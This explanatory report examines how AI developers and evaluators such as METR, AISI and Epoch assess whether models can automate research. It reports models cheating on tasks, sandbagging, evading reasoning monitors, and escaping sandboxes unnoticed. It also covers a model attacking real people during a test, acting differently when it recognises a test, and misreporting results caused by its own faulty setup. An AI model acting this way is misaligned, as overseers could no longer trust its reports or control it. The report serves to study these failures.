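Anthropic's research tasks were already close to saturation when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. By the February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, most of the company's autonomy evaluations had saturated, as METR noted in its review. Anthropic said in the report that it hoped to develop new ways to assess research ability, especially as the current ones saturated.

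In the meantime, Anthropic changed the ability it was trying to rule out. Relying partly on a survey of its staff, it argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk of the model automating any kind of research was therefore very low. This is still an inability argument, with a junior researcher's job as the test. But nobody can run that job as an automated exercise and score it, so the evidence for step 3 became people's opinions about whether the model could do the job.

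Mythos Preview followed in April. Anthropic offered it only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. The model's system card set out the method that Anthropic has since used for its frontier models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards (*System Card*, 2026).

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" in February and "low" in August. It cited the saturation of its most concrete tests and early signs that research might be accelerating. This is awkward because the tests stopped being informative just when there was more for them to detect.

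By September Anthropic had stopped using the old tasks for this purpose. It didn't run them on Mythos 5.1, explaining that recent models had exceeded the highest human scores on many of them and that the results were no longer a significant part of its decisions. Skipping them is a reasonable way to save staff time, but it means outsiders have lost a series of scores they could follow from one model to the next.

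### The evidence that replaced them

Anthropic now gives most weight to how Mythos 5.1 performed when its own staff used it. They used it extensively before its release, and the company says the model did not seem close to being able to replace its research scientists and engineers, especially the more senior ones. The model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, left important claims unverified or ignored key instructions. It sometimes kept repeating an action that wasn't working. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses are milder than those of some earlier models.

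Everyday use covers much that the old tasks left out, including vague requests, long projects and work that no program can score. But Anthropic doesn't quote any examples in the card, so readers can't judge how serious the failures were. Many of the failures are also matters of behaviour rather than ability, as the company acknowledges. A model that could check its claims but often doesn't is hard to delegate to, and in that sense it can't replace a researcher. Better training might fix the habit quickly, though, which would weaken the argument that the model can't do the job, without any large gain in underlying skill.

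Anthropic has also built a new test, CoBench, from real problems its engineers solved. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and must find the root cause of a problem. Another model then grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and potentially much more. Mythos 5.1 scored below 85%, so step 3 of the inability argument again has support, this time from a harder test.

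CoBench is a much better test of research work than a timed exercise, but its results are hard to interpret in detail. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic has the impression that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have run shorter investigations in the test. It doubts that this changed the score much, but if a model can stop investigating too soon, its score partly reflects how hard the evaluators pushed it. CoBench also covers only diagnosis. A model could score above 85% and still be poor at choosing what to investigate, so passing the test will again prove little when models reach that level.

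Anthropic's other condition is a doubling in the pace of progress, for which it uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is fixed at 130 on this index.

| Model | Index score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

The intervals overlap so much that the index can't reliably rank these three models. Anthropic is more interested in the trend. Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend line, and later models have stayed above it by a similar margin, so the company thinks there was a single jump and no lasting increase in the rate of progress. The scores fit that explanation, but a few models released within months of each other are weak evidence about a trend.

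The company also has internal measures of how much AI is speeding up its research. It says they don't show a sustained doubling that it can attribute to AI, but it has redacted many of them from its public risk report as sensitive. It admits that the measures lag, so it would struggle to detect a very recent acceleration.

Anthropic concluded from this evidence that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its research threshold, though the model meaningfully speeds up AI research in many circumstances. The conclusion is plausible, and the different kinds of evidence agree. But it is harder to check than a conclusion based on the model failing a test, because much of the evidence is staff impressions and figures that only Anthropic can see.

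### Who checks the results

One critic who reviewed OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 found that it listed outside evaluators for other categories but none for self-improvement. OpenAI changed this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested on its time-horizon suite. METR detected so much cheating by the model that it didn't consider the resulting time horizon a robust measure. It relied instead on other test results and on incident reports that OpenAI shared, and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

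That judgement was useful, but it didn't confirm OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of High. A model can be far from fully automating research and still help every researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would.

The GPT-6 Astra card, two months later, again includes no outside evaluation of self-improvement, only OpenAI's own five tests. Outside groups did examine other areas of the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested its biological abilities, the security company Irregular tested its hacking, and Britain's AI Security Institute examined how easily people could monitor its reasoning. The lack of outside testing for self-improvement matters more for Astra than it would have for earlier models, because Astra is more capable and scored higher on the debugging test. The pilot of embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November concerns alignment, safeguards and monitoring,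 so it may not fill this gap.

Anthropic had METR test Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. METR had access to the model and its visible reasoning for 10 business days and ran three tests. One of them, Sunlight, required the model to carry out open-ended research and write a report. The other two were the model-training contest and the conceptual-arguments test that METR also used on Claude Opus 5.5.

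Mythos 5.1 did much better in the training contest than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, although METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for such tasks. It remained below expert level on the open-ended research and the conceptual arguments, which require the most judgement. METR concluded that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks, but would still noticeably speed up researchers.

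This was a real check, since METR chose tests that revealed a weakness the optimisation tasks would have missed, but it was only partly independent. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also drew on its own knowledge of earlier models and, to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities, on a source it couldn't disclose. As with Opus 5.5, METR did not verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

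Outside review of the company's written argument is less regular. On 8 May, METR (2026) published a review of the automated-research section of the February report. The card for Mythos Preview had come out a month earlier, so Anthropic already had a stronger model than the one under review. METR published two versions, one on the report as it first received it and one on the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that people read the original. As one of these changes, METR wanted Anthropic to make clear that one respondent to the staff survey had never directly answered whether Opus 4.6 was likely to become a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. An internal reviewer could have caught this too, but might have had less reason to insist on a public correction.

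In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. The blogger approved of how much Anthropic had disclosed, including some alarming details it did not have to publish, provided it had not left out the worst.

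## Models that cheat, underperform or recognise a test

A failed test supports the inability argument only if the model failed because it lacked the ability. A model can also fail on purpose, or because the testers gave it a poor scaffold. It can pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and it may act differently if it recognises the test. These distortions lead to different mistakes about oversight.

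| Distortion | How ability looks | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that testers miss | Higher than it is | Too much oversight under a capability threshold, but too little checking of delegated work |
| Cheating that testers score as failure | Sometimes lower | Too little oversight |
| Sandbagging | Lower | Too little oversight |
| Recognising a test | Higher or lower | Either |
| Weak elicitation | Lower | Too little oversight |

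### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon suite and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

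| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people ten hours. It cheats in four of them. In the other six, it succeeds four times and fails twice.

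If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%. This measures how often the model does the job properly when it is free to cheat, which is the relevant figure for someone who would reject dishonest work. It is a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because the model cheated on four tasks and might have completed some of them honestly if it had tried.

If cheating counts as success, the model gets a passing score 80% of the time. A team that checked an agent's work only by running automatic tests would accept all of these passing results, so for that team the figure measures how much bad work could get through.

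If the testers leave out the cheating runs, the success rate is four out of six, or 67%. This estimates how the model would do if it never cheated, but only if the excluded runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the others. That is doubtful, since cheating is most useful on tasks the model can't otherwise do.

Leaving runs out also left METR with no data on Sol for several of its most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, including the one from its usual rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that 11.3 hours, taken literally, would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

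The choice of rule used to matter much less. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, its time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes if cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes if it counted as success. That is a difference of about 40%, compared with at least 24-fold for Sol.

Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR. OpenAI had caught the model deceiving people and getting around restrictions inside the company, and had told METR, so METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

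### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, has been a practical concern since at least 2025. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes GPT-5 underperforming in evaluations to avoid having abilities removed, so it could better achieve a long-term goal. Apollo Research also found that the goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was.

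OpenAI tested whether monitoring would detect deliberate underperformance by GPT-6 Astra. When it instructed the model to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor (a second AI model) reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The monitor caught none of Astra's cases on a coding benchmark. The first layer of OpenAI's working monitoring system, which also has access to the model's actions, caught almost none in either test.

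A fall of 16 percentage points could easily change a decision about safeguards. On OpenAI's research-debugging test, it would equal six or seven of the 41 bugs, enough to drop a model below a cut-off it would otherwise have passed.

Astra underperformed here because OpenAI told it to, so none of this shows that it underperformed in its real evaluations. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor without asking Astra to avoid it, the monitor did about as well as before. In a separate hacking test, however, merely mentioning a monitor made Astra's misconduct harder to detect from its reasoning, although a monitor that could also see its actions caught every case.

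### Reasoning that is harder to read

Testers rely on a model's written reasoning because its actions alone often don't show whether it failed on purpose. On 2 December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that this evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

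One of these properties is that models need to write their reasoning down to solve hard problems. AISI measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down its reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had reached about six minutes. In September, when AISI's estimate for Astra was 31 minutes, AISI warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training.

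Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. In the Astra system card, AISI also describes the model's reasoning as compressed, with more unclear phrases, but generally still possible to follow.

Monitoring actions alone doesn't make up for the loss. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a model can reach) while a monitor watched only their actions. It tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts the model carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.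 The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness has become common. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, and therefore concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment. Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness using tools that read its models' internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*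 (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

More realistic tests seem to reduce evaluation awareness. When OpenAI replayed its employees' past coding work with Astra in place of the original model, signs of it appeared in 9.6% of runs. That is far below Apollo's figures but well above the 0.76% in the original work, which used a mix of models.

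These rates don't show whether recognising a test makes a model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing on this. peralice tested it in a small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated it with an added opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

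peralice did this work in a couple of days, using one obvious trap, and calls the results very tentative. But they resemble what METR had worried about in June. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's wider benchmark, a third of the rate for the next-best model, and seemed "almost unbelievably honest". On closer inspection, some of its answers misdescribed what its own code did. A developer that relied on the benchmark score alone would probably supervise the model too lightly.

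Safety tests can also make agents look worse than they are in real work. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its behaviour, and giving it a false purpose made its behaviour worse. An agent might, for instance, try to get past an access warning that it mistook for a puzzle, but stop if it understood that the test was about caution.

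These results are compatible, because peralice's added line also correctly told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, testers should focus less on whether a model recognises a test and more on what it thinks the test measures.

Dismissing bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real would be a mistake. During an AISI test in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they used. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend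 counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment whether or not the model's reasoning suggests it thought the situation was simulated.

Most of this evidence concerns conduct, and how recognising a test affects ability scores is less clear. A model that recognises an ability test might try harder than it does in everyday work, in which case its score reflects what it can do but overstates what it usually does. It might also sandbag, deliberately scoring below its real ability.

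### Weak elicitation

The choice of scaffold can lower a model's score even when the model isn't deliberately underperforming. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold, but at under an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. METR couldn't run the two on exactly the same tasks, and suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different kind of work. Even so, a tester who had only Codex would have underestimated the model's time horizon by a factor of more than two.

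Broken tasks had a smaller effect. Removing seven that METR had identified as problematic raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR also allowed the model up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Gains beyond five million were modest, so a higher limit probably wouldn't have changed the result much.

Safety training can hide ability too. In one of OpenAI's tests of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, compared with 80% for experts. Many of its wrong answers were refusals or deliberately incomplete, and when OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure lies between the two. OpenAI reports both and uses the higher one as a cautious upper limit, which is sensible when deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

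### Remedies and their limits

When METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, one of several checks was to have an AI system review the model's reasoning. This review helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't sandbagging and also exposed many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR had separate evidence that this method works on hard problems. It gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer, and when a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, the writing almost always showed that it had used the clue.

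The method becomes less useful as models do more without writing anything down. Developers can help by not training models on how their reasoning looks, since such training could teach them to conceal it. But this may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, yet Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 61% of passages of roughly 1,000 tokens, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is still investigating why.

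Evaluators can also compare a model's score with the trend, since a model that does much worse than its predecessors and its training would suggest may be holding back. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score fell between the predictions of two trend lines, with doubling times of seven and four months, and took this as some reassurance.

This check is weakest in the most worrying case, when a model has made an unexpected leap and hides it, because its score will look normal. Trends can also move faster than evaluators allow for. In the same report, METR projected a worst-case horizon of about 13 and a half hours for OpenAI's models by April 2026. By March it had measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, on a newer suite. METR also relied partly on the long-term trend when it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models. That was reasonable, but it meant the time-horizon test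 itself contributed little to the judgement.

Testers can also train the model further on the kind of task in question, rewarding it for correct answers. If its score jumps after a little training, it probably had most of the ability already. This can make up for a poor scaffold or overcome a habit of refusing. It may also overcome sandbagging, though a model determined to underperform might resist the training. The method works best where a program can check the answers, so it is hard to use for research judgement. After a lot of training, testers can't easily tell whether they have revealed an ability or taught it. Outside testers also need the developer's help. METR lists access to Sol's full reasoning and a "railfree" version, but doesn't mention being able to train the model.

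Outsiders can't see how a developer trained a model, so METR asks the developer. It introduced an "assurance checklist" with GPT-5, and said OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its results weren't misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of similar assurances. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or put direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

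These are the right questions, but METR assumed the answers were true without verifying them. Although a false answer would be a serious matter for the company, an honest developer can also be wrong, because it may not know that its training has taught a model to hide something. The evaluation's independence was also limited, because OpenAI reviewed METR's report on Sol before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

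METR now wants to see more of the underlying evidence. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing a developer's internal incidents, whether its training may suppress signs of worse misalignment, and whether its agents could do serious harm undetected. This analysis would be better than a checklist at revealing problems the developer had missed, but it requires much deeper access.

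### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model completes a task and reviewers confirm that it didn't cheat, it can do that task. Later failures show that it is unreliable, but not that it lacks the ability. Testers can conclude from a failure that a model lacks the ability only if they can rule out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), weak elicitation, broken tasks and a scoring rule that marked a capable run as a failure.

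In the invented example used earlier for the inability argument, failing a test cut the chance that a model has a dangerous ability from 10% to 0.7%. Suppose that a model with the ability also has a one-in-five chance of failing because it sandbags or because the testers don't draw the ability out. A model that fails then has a 3.2% chance of having the ability, nearly five times as high as before. For a model that passes, the chance falls only from 35% to about 30%, so these problems weaken the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a pass.

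OpenAI reports no sign that Astra sandbagged of its own accord in the self-improvement tests, but the company probably couldn't have detected this reliably. Astra's scores alone are therefore a weak reason to relax oversight. A developer in this position should set lower cut-offs and keep safeguards that would still work if the model were more capable than it appears.

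## From passing tests to doing real work

A company deciding how much work to give an agent needs to know whether people can use the agent's work, as well as whether it can pass a test. In late 2026, work from even the models that top the benchmarks often needs corrections before people can use it.

### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

For much of 2024 and 2025, SWE-bench Verified was the coding score that AI developers quoted most often when they released a model. Its tasks come from SWE-bench, which academic researchers built in 2023 from 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the request and a copy of the code from before the fix. Hidden tests, taken from the project's own fix, check that the issue is resolved and nothing else has broken. Some requests were too vague to act on and some tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had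 93 software developers screen a sample. The 500 tasks it kept became SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026 OpenAI said that this benchmark, too, had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* page (2026) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

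Models score higher when they have seen the problems in advance and lower when the tests are faulty, but these two errors don't simply cancel out. For example, a hidden test might call a new function by the name the original developer chose, even though the bug report never mentions that name. A model that writes a correct fix but gives the function another name fails, while a model that remembers the original fix passes. Once models can solve nearly all the tasks with sound tests, any further gains may come largely from remembering the original fixes.

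### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Even perfect tests check only what the program does. In the billing example at the start, an agent could correct the invoices by adding a special case for 29 February in three files. This change would pass the hidden checks, but the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, would probably refuse it because anyone who later revised the date rules would have to find all three places.

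*FrontierCode 2.0*, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched on 27 October 2026, scores a change by whether a maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model in November. Maintainers might accept a larger share of its everyday changes, since benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that current models find hard.

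Evaluators need to score the same work both by tests and by whether it is ready to merge, so they can see how much the grading method matters. METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) did this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of 18 real tasks, but none of the passing changes was ready to merge. Typical problems were missing tests, missing documentation and poor code. That model is long out of date, so the gap may have narrowed.

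Some gap between passing tests and doing real work may remain. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI ability was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. That caution applies even to some programming work, because it is hard to check whether code will be easy to maintain.

### Freelance projects

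The Remote Labor Index measures agents on complete jobs, most of them outside software engineering. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design, video animation and game development. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good.

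The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose sixteenfold in about a year on work that people judged as a whole, so it isn't safe to assume that agents will improve slowly at messy work.

Fable 5.2 still failed more than half the projects, so a client who accepted its work without checking would usually get something worse than a professional would have supplied. The index also leaves out much of what makes a job difficult, because each project comes with a written brief and the agent doesn't have to negotiate changes with the client or fit its work into a team's. Many projects involve drawings, video or sound, so an agent can score low and still be excellent at programming.

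### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do regularly. In February one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his tasks over to AI, and it failed all of them, although he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch then built a larger set. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

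Epoch graded the results against the rubrics it would apply to an employee's work, and a score of 100% meant that it could safely automate the task. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The score also does not mean that Epoch is 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones.

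Models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks involving judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with too much information.

GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment. It capped the tested models' output at so low a length that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own faulty set-up had caused them.

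Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability. That same month, Kinniment and colleagues reported that METR's staff had a similar experience when they asked models to design evaluations.

Epoch's trial is better evidence of how models fail than of how much of a job they can do. Its standard is strict, since managers revise people's drafts too, and a draft that needs ten minutes of correction can save hours. The tasks also change as models improve. Epoch, which now partly automates basic chart-making, removed that task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average could stay low while AI takes over more of the organisation's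 work.

### How agents do on their own developers' work

OpenAI has a much larger sample, because its researchers use coding agents all day. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes its method. For each task that researchers gave an agent, an AI classifier estimates how long the task would take a person and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain.

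OpenAI published newer results on 18 November in a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The figures in this table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and are for tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
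| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely with the type of work. EconoTimes reports 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition allows for direction, this is compatible with agents finishing barely a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. OpenAI also reported that month that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of that length had involved at least one intervention.

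These figures cover the work that developers delegate, which no benchmark does. But they rely on an AI system to judge both how hard the work was and whether the agent succeeded. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the success rate look too high, if agents do worse on work that is hard to assess. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and may hold back jobs they expect an agent to get wrong. As agents improve, researchers will probably trust them with harder work, so the success rate could rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

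Google reached a similar overall conclusion in October. The safety report in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it does find that AI is automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

Naam used the two companies' data to compare time horizons at an 80% success rate. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Horizons from the original *AI 2027* scenario, an influential forecast of very rapid progress, were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively. Faisal gives Naam's real-work horizons as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

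The long horizons in this comparison are Naam's estimates, not METR measurements. Naam based them on scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. That index can misjudge a model's programming ability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Since METR's tasks are mostly technical work on computers, an estimate from the overall score could overstate Astra's horizon.

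The ratios also depend on the choice of model. The 33-fold and 41-fold ratios compare each company's data with the estimated horizons of the corresponding models. Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, which use an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. These are larger partly because the best model has a longer horizon than the models behind the companies' data, so the matched ratios are fairer.

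The human completion times may not be comparable either. METR's come from people who are new to a project, while OpenAI described its measure only as the estimated time a human would take. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for an employee who knows the code and needs a third as long as a newcomer (an invented figure), a 33-fold gap shrinks to 11-fold.

Real requests also include some that no agent could complete, perhaps because a file is missing or the researcher abandons the idea. METR tries to remove tasks like these from its suite. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent has to succeed on about 94% of the possible ones:

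0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 0.94

On METR's curve with a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 94% horizon is a sixteenth of it. If some requests are impossible, so that an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, its 80% horizon would appear four times too short. Naam responds to this objection in an addendum, but the size of any correction depends on how common impossible requests are.

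OpenAI's stricter rule on interventions has a similar effect. In METR's tests nobody can step in, so the agent passes or fails on its own. At work, a researcher whose plans have changed may interrupt an agent that is doing well, and under OpenAI's rule the task then no longer counts as completed without help.

The success rate that Naam chose affects the result as well. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two time bands, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, gives these rough horizons:

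| Horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The October figure at 80% matches the adjusted figure Faisal reports. It is less certain than it looks, because 16 minutes is far below the two-to-eight-hour range of the data. In the table, agents became much better at long jobs but not much more dependable on short ones, which may explain why Naam found such slow progress on real work.

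At the 50% success level, the time horizon on real work doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's latest suite. The horizon on real work was still shorter, but the gap grew by only about half in seven months. Faisal reports that Naam, using the 80% level, found that the gap had roughly tripled since June.

Real work is clearly harder for these models than METR's original tasks. Faisal reports that OpenAI says so, and Epoch's trial supports this. But the ratio of 33 is not a reliable measure of how much harder, since ordinary differences in timing and scoring could account for a large part of it. Naam makes a stronger case in warning against treating a test horizon as the length of job a company can hand over unchecked.

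The comparison also contains little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam addresses the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead. Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Astra on the Remote Labor Index, so OpenAI's results may not apply to every developer.

### Supervising an agent that does poor work

This evidence counts against claims that AI is about to automate research completely. OpenAI's Critical threshold and one of Anthropic's two tests are met only by models that can take over essentially all of the research. Agents that need help with most four-to-eight-hour tasks are not close to that, so a developer can reasonably cite such figures in deciding that a model falls short.

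It would need to update them often, because the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and OpenAI has followed GPT-6 Astra with a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures are also weaker evidence against a large speed-up than against full automation, which a speed-up wouldn't require.

An agent's poor work doesn't justify supervising it less. Astra's mistake in Epoch's pilot experiment would have been dangerous in a safety evaluation. An agent that gave the tested model too little room to answer, then reported the missing answers as a lack of ability, could persuade a developer to relax its safeguards. This could happen without anyone intending harm if the developer relied on the agent's conclusion without checking how it ran the test.

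The damage a careless agent can do depends largely on its access. If an agent usually fails to write good serving code without help, a company can still let it draft the code, as long as it can't deploy its changes and a person reviews them before they go live. If the agent could deploy changes directly, an ordinary flaw in its code could cause a failure for every user.

Agents succeed at monitoring training runs 79% of the time, but they still fail at about one task in five, and these failures can call for a different kind of check. A missed fault in a training run can be harder to notice than code that crashes, because it may leave no visible sign. The company could occasionally introduce a harmless fault to see whether the agent reports it.

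Developers should also be careful about treating fewer interventions purely as progress, because they can mean less oversight. When stepping in to correct an agent, a researcher sees what it is doing. As agents finish more tasks alone, this happens less often, so the company needs to review a sample of the unassisted work instead.

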